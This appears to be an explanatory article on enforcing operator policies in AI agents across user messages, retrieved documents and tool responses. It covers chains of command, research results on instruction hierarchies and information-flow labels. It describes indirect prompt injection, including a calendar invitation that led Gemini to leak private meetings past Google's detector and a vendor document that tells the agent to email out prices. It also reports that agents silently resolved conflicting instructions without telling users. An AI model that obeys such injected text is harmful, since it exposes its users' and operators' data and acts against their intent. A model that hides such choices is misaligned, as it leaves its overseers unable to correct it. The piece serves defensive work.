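# Applying and combining policies across everything an AI agent reads: user messages, retrieved documents and tool responses

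## What an agent reads and what it means to combine policies

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, step by step, to complete a task. It may search a company's files, book a meeting or send an email. The organisation that deploys the agent, its operator, configures it, and a user then gives it work. The model also reads documents that the agent retrieves, responses from the programs it calls, descriptions of those programs, notes stored from earlier sessions and messages from other agents. Each of these is a source, and any of them can change what the agent does next.

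Operators write policies to limit what an agent may do with this material. A company usually has several policies in force at once, covering privacy, security and its own business procedures. These have to work together while the agent reads from many sources and acts over many steps.

### One run of an agent

Suppose Ana, who works in purchasing, asks an agent to summarise a document from a vendor and email her the summary. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) opens with a version of this case to introduce FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions against written rules.

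The agent handles the request in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents are built around the same one. Software around the model first assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the list of available tools and Ana's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text, and passes them to the model. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside program. Here it calls a file-reading tool with the name of the vendor's document. The software runs the tool, appends the tool response (the text of the document) to the prompt and queries the model again. This time the model may write the summary, request another file or call the email tool. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer for Ana.

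An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it reaches that message, as Bolin notes, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. The vendor's document therefore stays in front of the model at every later step, including steps that have nothing to do with summarising it. If Ana replies with a further request, the earlier messages and tool calls go into the next prompt too. (Some systems search for relevant documents before the model first runs. In Ana's case the agent fetches the document itself, so the retrieved document is also a tool response.)

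Codex gives each message in the prompt one of four roles, listed here in decreasing order of how much weight the content should have: system, developer, user and assistant. The roles don't reliably show who wrote a message. Codex sends instructions gathered from several places, a description of the working directory and then the message the user typed, all under the user role. Tool definitions can come from outside servers, so the prompt can also include a third party's description of its own tool.

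The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database engine, which can keep commands separate from stored data. Programmers have long used that separation to stop attackers from inserting commands through web forms. A language model predicts the next token from all the preceding text, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark passages as data, or train a model to favour real instructions over text in the data that resembles them. In David C's view, these measures make attacks harder but add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

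The user's words are often a small part of the sequence. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, ran a coding agent on software-repair tasks and found in preliminary experiments that tool responses made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The share varies with the task. *Agent-Omit* (2026) reports 52.2% on a simulated shopping site, with another 45.1% for the model's own reasoning and 2.7% for its actions. Both breakdowns cover only what a run adds after the opening prompt, so neither gives the user's exact share. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined runs from more recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found that tool responses took up the largest share of the accumulated text. Volume is only a rough proxy for risk, since one sentence can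 carry an attack.

A filter on user messages would check Ana's single request and let the vendor's document through unexamined. Developers can easily end up with such a filter. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails (automated checks on incoming text) run on the initial user input, and only for the first agent in a workflow. Developers can add guardrails to tools, but these run only on the function tools they are attached to, according to OpenAI's guide to guardrails and approvals. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says input guardrails should cover tool results and stored memory as well as user input. It adds that these checks often miss attacks and often block harmless text, so wider coverage alone is not enough.

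### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, someone with no direct access to an AI system hides instructions in a document or tool response, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate for interview. The system treats that text as an instruction, although the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

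A case made public in January 2026 shows how little the attacker needs. Google's assistant Gemini can read its user's Google Calendar and create events in it. *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, from the security company Miggo, describes how its researchers sent a target an ordinary calendar invitation. The description field held a few lines of plain English, worded like a request the calendar's owner might make. Nothing happened until the owner asked Gemini a routine question about a free day. To answer it, Gemini loaded the calendar's events, including the invitation, and followed the text in the description. It summarised the owner's meetings for one day, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new event, and then told the owner that the slot was free. In many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

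Gemini had permission to take both actions, because a calendar assistant needs to read and create meetings. The attacker had no right to see the private meetings, but used Gemini's access to see them. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C argues that developers should think of language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and limit the harm that a confused one can do.

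A check on the owner's question would have found nothing wrong. The invitation also got past a separate language model that Google had deployed to detect malicious prompts. According to Miggo, the text contained no suspicious string for a detector to catch. It was a plausible request, and it was harmful because of who had written it and what Gemini was able to do. This fits David C's warning against lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. The Hacker News reported that Google has since fixed the flaw. Miggo itself staged the attack, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how often anyone used it.

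Ana's request can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose that the vendor's document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The run, adapted from the sequence of events in Palumbo and colleagues, then goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system message configures the agent | The operator |
| 2 | Ana asks for a summary of the vendor's document by email | Ana |
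| 3 | The agent calls the file-reading tool on the document | The model |
| 4 | The tool returns the document, with the hidden instruction in it | The vendor, or someone who altered the document |
| 5 | The agent calls the same tool on an internal price file | The model |
| 6 | The tool returns the prices | Ana's company |
| 7 | The agent attempts to send an email to an outside address | The model |

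The attempt in step 7 is an ordinary use of the email tool. Palumbo and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the call alone whether it is safe. The same call is harmless if the email draws only on a public document, but unsafe if its text depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. They also choose not to model why the agent attempted it. The agent may have obeyed the hidden instruction or misunderstood Ana, and a defence should stop the leak in either case.

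### What counts as a policy

The word "policy" causes trouble here because the people who would have to stop that email use it for different things. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, surveyed papers and software frameworks for generative AI and sorted their uses of "policy" into six groups. Lawyers mean regulations, such as the EU's data-protection law. Others mean limits on content and behaviour, such as removing personal information from answers or blocking hateful speech. Businesses mean their own rules, such as when a passenger may change a flight for free. Security engineers mean access control and identity checks, and the people who run the servers mean service levels and deployment requirements. The last group includes specifications for how a model should respond to sensitive questions, as well as a technical sense from reinforcement learning, where a policy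 can be the trained model itself.

Baracaldo defines a policy as "a set of requirements that once specified can be enforced by a machine". Five of the six groups meet this definition. Regulations do not, because someone first has to break them down into smaller requirements. For example, a program cannot enforce a data-protection statute directly, but it can find and remove Social Security numbers in outgoing text. The individual statements in a policy are its rules. One rule at Ana's company might forbid any email to an outside address if its content may derive from the price file. To apply this rule, the software needs a record of where the content came from. Designers therefore attach labels to content, which are machine-readable marks of how far to trust it and who may see it.

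The definition of a policy covers an access rule that ordinary code can apply with the same result every time. It also covers a requirement that a model not flatter its users, which at present only another statistical method can judge. Baracaldo accepts both as policies but insists that they give different levels of assurance. The definition is broad because one application may need all these kinds of policy, applied in different places. Some govern a single exchange with the model, while others govern a long conversation, a tool, the order of the agent's steps, the machine that hosts the agent or the agent's stored memory. According to Baracaldo, the communities behind these policies tend to build tools that handle one policy at a time.

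### Three senses of combining policies

"Combining policies" for an agent can mean any of three tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the others.

One task is to combine policies across sources, so that a single set of requirements governs what the agent may do in response to each of them: the operator's instructions, Ana's messages, retrieved documents and tool responses. This failed in the Gemini case, where text from a stranger's invitation had the same effect as a request from the calendar's owner. Such a failure can happen without contradictory rules or a long chain of actions. If the vendor's document contains an instruction to accept the vendor's offer, and the software treats it as Ana's own, one permitted reply is enough to commit her company.

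Policies also have to be combined when several rules apply to one action. In Baracaldo's example, one rule forbids an agent from sending emails and another requires it to email an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Identifying every source correctly and keeping a complete record of the agent's steps does not settle which rule to follow. Access-control systems have long resolved such conflicts with a further rule that decides which policy prevails. Many frameworks for language models instead select a policy by comparing its wording with the user's request, and Baracaldo regards conflict resolution as an open problem.

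The remaining task is to combine checks across the steps of a workflow. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on an item without approval and up to $250 in a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the limit for a single item, but together they cost $270, which breaks the daily limit. The violation involves no attacker and no conflict between rules, and it can't be detected by checking any one purchase on its own.

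Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate checks on individual steps cannot help with such cases. This is true by definition, since a check that also receives the day's running total is no longer a check on one step. The argument matters in practice because many existing controls check only individual steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes a similar point about static access control, which grants or refuses an action without regard to the agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken in the run. Ana's company might reasonably permit its agent to read the price file and to send email. Under static access control, both permissions remain valid at step 7, when the agent has the prices in its prompt and an outside address in the recipient field.

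## Deciding which sources may give instructions

Before Ana's company can write a rule about outgoing email, it has to decide which sources have authority, meaning that the agent should follow their instructions. The companies that make language models publish a default order of authority and train their models to follow it, so an operator that builds on one of these models starts with that order.

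### The default order

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root rules come first. They exist only in the Model Spec, and no message can override them. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, come second, followed by instructions from developers (the customers who build on OpenAI's models, and so usually the operator) and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank below these. For example, a user can override the default against swearing just by asking the model to talk like a pirate. The lowest rank, "No Authority", covers tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone else's message.

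To apply this order, a model first collects candidate instructions from the Model Spec and from all unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the rank of the message that contains it. The model then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranking instruction, have been replaced by a later message of the same rank, or look like mistakes. Text in a tool response is a candidate only if a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to it. In Ana's run, the model should therefore exclude the hidden instruction in the vendor's document at the start, however urgent its wording.

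This is the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the chain of command in either.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written to guide Anthropic's Claude models, bases authority on people rather than messages. Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, operators and users, trusted in roughly that order. Everything else is a non-principal, including other people in the conversation, other AI agents, and "conversational inputs" such as documents, search results and tool results. The order is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. If Ana's company forbids its agent to discuss salaries, the agent should still tell Ana that it can't help with this.

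The two documents lead to much the same defaults for the sources that an agent reads:

| Source | Authority by default | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | High, within limits that the model's maker sets | It configures the agent and takes responsibility for its use |
| User | Below the operator, with some protections that the operator cannot remove | The agent works for the user inside the operator's product |
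| Retrieved document | None | A stranger may have written it, and sharing a document differs from issuing its instructions |
| Tool response | None, unless someone with authority delegates some | A program produced it, often from text by outsiders |
| Tool description | None of its own, but it may arrive in a message with the operator's rank | The operator chose the tool, but a third party may have written the description |
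| Another agent | None for the results it returns; an agent that hands out work acts as operator or user for the agent that receives it | Authority depends on the role in the exchange |

The entry for tool descriptions is an inference from how OpenAI delivers them. A system or developer message lists the available tools and their documentation. If the model applied the chain of command literally, a description from an outside server would have the same authority as that message. An operator would do better to treat the description as information about how to call the tool, and to read it before connecting the tool.

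Anthropic considers a case in which Claude divides a task among other copies of itself. The coordinating copy instructs the others as their operator or user would, but the results they send back are conversational inputs, with no more authority than a web page. This matters if one of the copies has read a document containing an attacker's instructions, because its report may repeat them in clean, confident prose.

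OpenAI and Anthropic both treat instructions in a tool response as information by default, but they differ on how a model may depart from that default. OpenAI allows authority to be delegated to tool outputs. In October 2025 it clarified that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Under Anthropic's approach, if Ana shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but it should take their presence into account when deciding how to do what she asked. Both approaches depend heavily on the model's judgement of what Ana wants, and a skilled attacker will write instructions that seem to match it.

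OpenAI and Anthropic differ more clearly on quoted text. OpenAI draws the line partly by format, counting unquoted words in Ana's message as hers but not quoted ones, while Anthropic's example of the shared email depends on where the content came from. Software can check quotation marks more easily than origin, but the format test can fail if Ana pastes a vendor's letter into her message without quotation marks. In September 2025, OpenAI added guidance on "implicitly quoted instructions", under which the model should consider more than punctuation. An operator can give users a separate field for pasted material so that the model doesn't have to guess.

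### Obeying a source and believing it

An agent should decide whether to believe a source separately from whether to obey it, because the answers often differ. The price file in Ana's company is probably the best available evidence of its prices, but the agent should never send an email because of an instruction in that file. The vendor's document is good evidence of what the vendor is offering but poor evidence of whether the offer is a bargain. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude might reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of a low-quality website, without obeying instructions from either.

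Conversely, a user has the authority to give instructions but may be wrong or lying. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says she is a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. Claude cannot check the claim, and how much it should trust the claim depends on the setting. The operator can instruct Claude to trust what users say about their occupation without giving them any more authority over the agent.

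An agent that takes instructions only from the right sources can still make serious mistakes by believing the wrong sources. If the vendor's document gives a false bank account number, there is no instruction to discard under the chain of command, and the agent may pay a thief while doing exactly what Ana asked. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of the eight models tested, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct. Ranking the sources of instructions does not prevent this kind of error, which is one reason to use labels.

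### Cases that the order leaves open

Suppose Ana tells the agent to follow a file containing a checklist for registering a new vendor. The file has no authority by default, but ignoring its steps would defeat her request. Under OpenAI's rule on delegation, her instruction gives the file some of her authority, though it is difficult to decide how much.

Ana can't give the file more authority than she has, so a step that breaks one of the operator's rules fails just as it would if she had typed it herself. Anthropic sets a similar limit for operators, who may give users as much trust as they have themselves, but no more. The file's authority is also limited to Ana's purpose. Asking for the vendor's tax number is part of the task, but sending the vendor the internal price file is not, even though "follow the steps" literally includes it. Because the checklist may have changed since Ana last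 read it, and may link to another page with further steps, a cautious design would limit the delegation to the file and task she named and have the agent ask her before any step that affects someone outside the company. OpenAI likewise expects an agent to fill in missing details of a task itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions.

A different problem arises when Ana asks the agent to submit a hotel bill and its search returns the company's own expense policy, which requires a manager's approval for anything above €200. The policy has no authority because it arrived in a tool response, but it records what the operator wants. The agent can still reach the right result by treating the text as evidence of the company's rules rather than as an instruction, inferring that Ana wants a claim the company will accept, and asking for the approval. OpenAI's clarification about implicit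 authority seems to allow this.

The reasoning holds only if the document really is the company's policy. Anyone who can add files to the search index could plant a fake under the same heading, saying that claims below €5,000 need no receipt. Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of text in a user's message that is supposedly from the operator, and to give it only the user's level of trust unless something verifies the claim. By the same logic, an agent should not trust a search result more because it is labelled a policy. The operator can remove the doubt by naming the genuine file in its own instructions or copying the policy into them. It can also set firm spending limits in software outside the model, where no retrieved document can change them.

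These cases might suggest the shortcut of letting untrusted text make the agent more careful but never less. A forged expense policy could then add a required approval but not remove one. Anthropic accepts a version of this shortcut for text in the user's message. If the operator permits swearing, but text in the user's message claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply without finding out who wrote it.

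The shortcut fails when a web page forbids the agent to answer. The security company Forcepoint found such a page in April 2026. An agent that accepted restrictions from anyone would let any website shut it down. Other restrictions would be harder to notice. The vendor's document could tell AI systems not to compare its prices with those of competitors, and Ana would receive a summary without the comparison and with no sign that anything had been left out.

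Claude can simply stop swearing because the passage came in the user's message, and Claude would stop if the user asked. Anthropic's reason for this exception doesn't extend to a web page, which has no comparable authority. Restrictions need authority just as permissions do, even though a mistaken restriction usually does less harm. In Ana's case, the agent should make the comparison and mention that the vendor's document contained text meant to prevent it.

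### How reliably models keep the order

All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

Laddha and colleagues trace the ranking to a 2024 proposal that models should place system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. More recent work trains models to keep this order through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that scores well as a model attempts many tasks. OpenAI, evaluating its own method, reports that models trained on suitable tasks with conflicting instructions respond better to safety rules in the system prompt and resist more of the injections planted in tool outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also reports better resistance to direct prompt injection,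 where the attacker talks to the model, but Ana's problem is indirect injection.

Better scores don't show what a model is responding to when it follows the operator. A system prompt normally comes first, arrives in the system role and reads like a policy, and any of these might explain the result. Laddha and colleagues designed their study to separate these explanations. They prepared 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. In one scenario, five sources each specify a different style of capitalisation for the names in a data file. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, the order of three steps, or whether to refuse an action. The instructions came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and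 changed its position, its role or the label that named its source. They scored the replies with code rather than a second language model.

They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They ran the Qwen models both with and without written reasoning before the answer. This made 26 combinations of model and setting, with almost 1.9 million scored replies.

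The position of conflicting instructions had a large effect on which one the models followed. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the first won in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either of them. When they were in separate messages, the first won in only 23% to 63% of such replies, and the later one won more often in 16 of the 26 combinations. In every Qwen model, an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation lost most of its conflicts with later instructions, and in Qwen3-14B without reasoning it won about 6% of the time. This is bad for agents because retrieved documents and tool responses nearly always come after the operator's instructions.

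The system role gave less protection than its rank implies. For choices about tools and files, the researchers also sent the operator's text as an ordinary user message, still placed first and labeled as the operator's policy. The text took precedence more often there than in the real system message (or developer message, for gpt-oss) in all 26 combinations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Other models may behave differently, so moving policies into user messages on this evidence would be rash. But an operator can't assume that the system role is what makes a model follow a policy.

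Some models also gave the user's instructions only weak priority over those in tool results. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the user's instruction over the tool's only about 53% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

The gpt-oss models did better. When they followed one of the conflicting instructions at all, it was usually the operator's. OpenAI trained them to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, so this is some evidence that the training works. It is not conclusive, because the model families differ in many other ways. The study is also a limited guide to security, because it covers none of the leading closed models and most of its conflicts concern harmless choices. A model that follows an instruction about capitalisation in a tool result might still refuse an instruction there to disclose the company's prices.

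Closed models also struggle when there are more privilege levels to rank. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) reports results from ManyIH-Bench, whose 853 tasks contain instructions with up to 12 explicit privilege levels. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, compared with more than 99% on conventional tests with two levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. These results predate newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well score higher. Still, the gap between the two kinds of test shows that success with an operator and a user is weak evidence that an agent can also rank several tools, files and other agents.

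### Sources without a rank

Some conflicts have no correct answer under either company's order. Pandey studied memory, which stores a user's preferences and history, and skills, which are files where a developer sets out a procedure for the agent to follow. Operators often add both to an agent, and both usually enter the prompt as blocks of text in the same place, with nothing to show which should take priority. Pandey argues that neither fixed order works well, because the agent ignores a user's legitimate exceptions if skills always take priority, and an old habit can override a security update if memory always does.

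The experiment used 52 scenarios, 13 for each of four types of conflict: facts, output format, procedures and permissions. In a conflict over permissions, for example, the memory contains a rule against any database migration without the user's approval, while the skill contains an instruction to migrate immediately if the agent finds a mismatch. Pandey ran three open-weight models under three conditions: a baseline, one with the order of memory and skill reversed, and one with an added statement that the skill takes absolute precedence. This produced 1,383 scored runs.

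The models did not consistently follow either source, and they differed most on permissions, where a wrong choice can do the most damage. In conflicts over facts and procedures, moving the skill closer to the task made models follow it more often in all six combinations of model and conflict type. If order made no difference, such a uniform pattern would arise about 3% of the time. In conflicts over format, moving the skill closer made models follow it less often. The explicit statement of precedence helped the two stronger models, but they still disobeyed the skill in 3% to 10% of cases. It made the smallest model do worse on facts and procedures.

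The agents rarely mentioned that they had chosen between conflicting instructions. In 89% of Pandey's runs, the user was not told about the contradiction. When the agent acted through a tool call, it wrote no accompanying text in 98.8% of runs, partly because models often make tool calls without commentary. Laddha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different setting. Their keyword search showed that at most 2.9% of the replies that settled a conflict between two sources flagged it or hedged. An operator that relies on the agent to report conflicting instructions will therefore miss most of them.

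### What a trained ranking is good for

A trained ranking helps the model respond sensibly when Ana's request conflicts with the operator's instructions, and it makes many injected instructions less likely to succeed. It also covers requirements that ordinary code cannot check, such as whether a reply stays within the spirit of a company's guidance. Operators can help by stating which files have authority, ranking memory and skills explicitly, and testing their instructions in the positions where the agent will read them.

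Training a model to rank its sources of instructions cannot guarantee that an action will never happen, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has many opportunities to fail. If a model keeps the correct order in 99% of conflicts, and the conflicts are independent, the chance that it gets through 100 of them without a mistake is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Real conflicts are not independent, and an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again, so the true figure could be better or much worse.

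For the email at step 7, the ranking makes the agent less likely to try to send the prices, but something else has to stop it if it tries. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against what the authenticated user may do, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations. Such a check doesn't depend on the model ranking its sources correctly, but it does require knowing where the email's content came from.

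## Labelling content as it enters

To trace where an email's content came from, software has to record the origin of each piece of text when it arrives. The record is usually a pair of labels. An integrity label records how trustworthy the origin is, and a confidentiality label records who may receive the content. The vendor's document comes from outside Ana's company, so it has low integrity. The price file is a reliable company record, but only a few people may see it.

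Both labels go back to 1970s computer security. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace them to three models and adapt those models for agents that keep data between requests. Dorothy Denning's model gives every value in a program a security class and lets information flow only where an ordering of the classes allows it. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects secrecy by preventing sensitive data from flowing to a destination that lacks clearance for it. Kenneth Biba's model applies the same kind of ordering to trust, so low-integrity data may not influence an action that requires higher-integrity inputs.

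Biba's rule can protect against the false bank account number in the vendor's document, which a ranking of instructions cannot catch. Software can record that the number came from an untrusted source and refuse to use it in a payment.

### Ordering and combining labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to combine labels. In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or secret. The notation *a* ⊑ *b* means that label *b* is at least as restrictive as label *a*, so trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. The join of two labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two labels have a join and also a most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either, but agents need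 only the joins.

"Public" and "secret" are too coarse for most companies, so a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the content. A smaller set is more restrictive, and the join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. Costa and colleagues give an example in which A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read text derived from both.

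A full label is a pair (*i*, *R*), where *i* is the integrity and *R* is the set of permitted readers. Two labels combine one part at a time:

(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (*i*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>)

Mixed content therefore takes the lowest trust of any source and keeps only the readers that all the sources share. Suppose that the vendor has published its document, and that only Ana and her colleague Ben may read the price file. A summary that draws on both gets this label:

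| Content | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's document | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Price file | Trusted | Ana, Ben |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |

The summary is more restricted than either source. Ana may receive it, but the outside address at step 7 may not, because its owner is not among the two permitted readers. The order in which the agent read the files makes no difference to the result, and reading one of them twice adds nothing. (Girrens and Wang put "trusted" at the top of their integrity order, where Costa and colleagues put it at the bottom, but their rule gives the same answer.)

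The two parts of a label are independent. If the vendor had sent Ana a private quotation, the document would be both untrusted and confidential, so the company should not forward it to a competing vendor.

### Who assigns the label

The developer of a tool often knows best what the tool returns. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes the labels of Costa and colleagues as an experimental feature. A developer can attach a label to each item a tool returns or declare one integrity level for the whole tool. In Microsoft's example, a tool reads bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tool marks every report as untrusted because outsiders write them. It then checks whether the code repository is public and sets the confidentiality label to match.

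A single fixed label would not work for the file-reading tool in Ana's run, because the tool returned both the vendor's document and the price file. The tool could take the permitted readers from each file's access permissions, but permissions don't show who wrote the text. If Ana saves the vendor's document in her own folder, it gets her folder's permissions even though the vendor wrote it. So the company has to record a file's origin when it arrives, for example by keeping files from outside in a separate folder.

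A classifier, a program that sorts text by its content, can also assign labels. It can help with confidentiality by finding sensitive content that nobody marked, such as a salary table. It is much less suitable for deciding integrity, because an attacker can write the text that it classifies.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, places labels in the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that have to work correctly for its security to hold. Tools and their responses generally lie outside this base. So if an outside server marks its own response as trusted, the operator should treat the mark as an unverified claim. The operator's own code can assign the real label when it receives the response.

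Messages and tool descriptions also need labels. Costa and colleagues normally treat the operator's and user's opening messages as trusted and public, though their design permits other labels. "Public" would be wrong if Ana typed a price from the internal file into her request. If she pasted in a vendor's letter, "trusted" would be wrong for the letter unless pasted text had its own field and label. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trusted, while Girrens and Wang allow for an attacker who writes them. Allowing for such an attacker is safer when the operator connects tools from outside servers.

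### When a tool response has no label

Developers will forget to label some tools, so an operator needs a default. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool response as untrusted and public unless the operator changes the setting. Microsoft says that a forgotten tool therefore "fails closed rather than open".

This is true of integrity but not of confidentiality. If nobody labelled the tool that reads the price file, the prices would count as public, and a confidentiality check would let the agent email them to anyone. A separate integrity check might still stop the email, but the operator would be relying on one check instead of the planned two. A stricter default would allow only the user who made the request to see unlabelled responses. The agent then could not send the vendor a page from the company's public catalogue until someone labelled the catalogue tool. Users would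 notice and report that problem, whereas a leak of prices could go unnoticed.

Microsoft's documentation also describes two fallbacks for a tool with no declared integrity. In one passage, the tool's response gets the configured default, and in another it gets the combined label of the tool's inputs. The difference matters for a file reader, because its only input may be a trusted file name that Ana typed, while the file may come from a stranger. An operator should test which fallback applies before relying on either.

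Girrens and Wang avoid this ambiguity by giving every tool a baseline label and joining it with the labels of the tool's inputs. The baseline accounts for tools that can return sensitive data in response to a public query, or untrusted data in response to a trusted one. The input labels still matter because processing does not make content more trustworthy, so a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted.

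In Agent Framework, by contrast, a tool's declared integrity level replaces the level of its inputs. Microsoft recommends declaring a level for tools that fetch new data, not for tools that transform existing text. If a developer declared a summarising tool to be trusted, its summary of the vendor's words would be treated as trusted text.

### Whole responses and single fields

Tool responses often mix fields of different origin. An email to Ana includes an arrival time, which her company's server recorded, and a body, which the sender wrote. If the software puts one label on the whole response, that label is the join of the fields' labels, so the untrusted body makes the arrival time untrusted too. The agent then cannot use the arrival time for an action that requires trusted data, such as registering that the vendor's bid came in before the deadline.

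Costa and colleagues let a tool label any part of a structured response, and each label covers everything beneath that part. A developer can label the whole email, each field or something in between. With separate labels, the arrival time is trusted and the body is untrusted, so software could compare the time with the deadline without the model reading the body. But the developer has to know exactly who produced each field, because an email can also carry a date set by the sender's computer, which a vendor who had missed the deadline could falsify.

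Labelling by field can also protect too little. Microsoft says that in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office software assistant, the sensitivity label on a meeting invitation applies to the body but not to the date, time or recipients. If a user asks which meetings are on Monday, Copilot can answer from those fields without showing the label. For a meeting about a possible merger, the list of recipients may be the most sensitive part. A cautious developer would start with one label for the whole response and separate a field only when a task needs it.

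### Permission-aware retrieval

When an agent searches a company's files, permission-aware retrieval can check confidentiality before any text reaches the model, so that the search returns only documents the requester may open. This is safer than retrieving everything and instructing the model to keep some of it secret, because the model cannot disclose text it never received.

The search has to check the user's access, not the agent's. An agent often runs under its own account, which needs access to whatever any employee might ask about. Suppose Dan, who works in the warehouse and may not open the price file, asks the agent about prices. If the search checks the agent's account, it returns the file and the agent tells Dan its contents. The agent is then a confused deputy. No attacker is involved, and the agent's account was entitled to open the file. If the search checks Dan's access instead,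 the file stays out of the prompt.

Checking the user's access also ensures that the user can receive the result. If the agent retrieves only documents that Ana may read, she is in every reader set and so also in their intersection. Without this check, the agent might also retrieve a contract that only Ben and Carla may read. The permitted readers of the summary would then shrink from Ana and Ben to Ben alone, and Ana could not receive the summary she had asked for.

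Copilot uses the requesting user's permissions, and Microsoft tells administrators that Copilot cannot bypass them to gain wider access. Microsoft also says that if a file's label encrypts it, Copilot Cowork, a version of the assistant for longer tasks, requires the user to have the right to copy the text as well as view it.

A shared conversation needs a further check because other people can read the answer. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in group channels, checks the rights of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel. If Ana asks it about prices in a channel that includes Dan, he may see the answer even if he isn't allowed to read its sources. Microsoft warns the asker of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. A stricter test would use the reader sets to let the agent post an answer only if every member of the channel may read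 every source.

Permission-aware retrieval doesn't prevent leaks when the permissions themselves are too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that many employees can open far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and group access that nobody has reviewed for years. People rarely found these files because searching took too long, but an agent can search them in seconds. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen agents reveal important information to employees who should not have had access to it in many cases. Zenity sells products that monitor agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft also calls this kind of oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

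The check does nothing for integrity, since Ana is fully entitled to open the vendor's document with its hidden instruction.

### How Copilot's output inherits labels

Many companies already use sensitivity labels, such as "General" or "Confidential", on their documents. A label may add a footer or encrypt the document so that only certain people can open it. When Copilot Cowork creates a document or email from labelled sources, the new item inherits the highest-priority label and that label's protection settings. Administrators give each label a priority number, and a higher number usually means more sensitive content.

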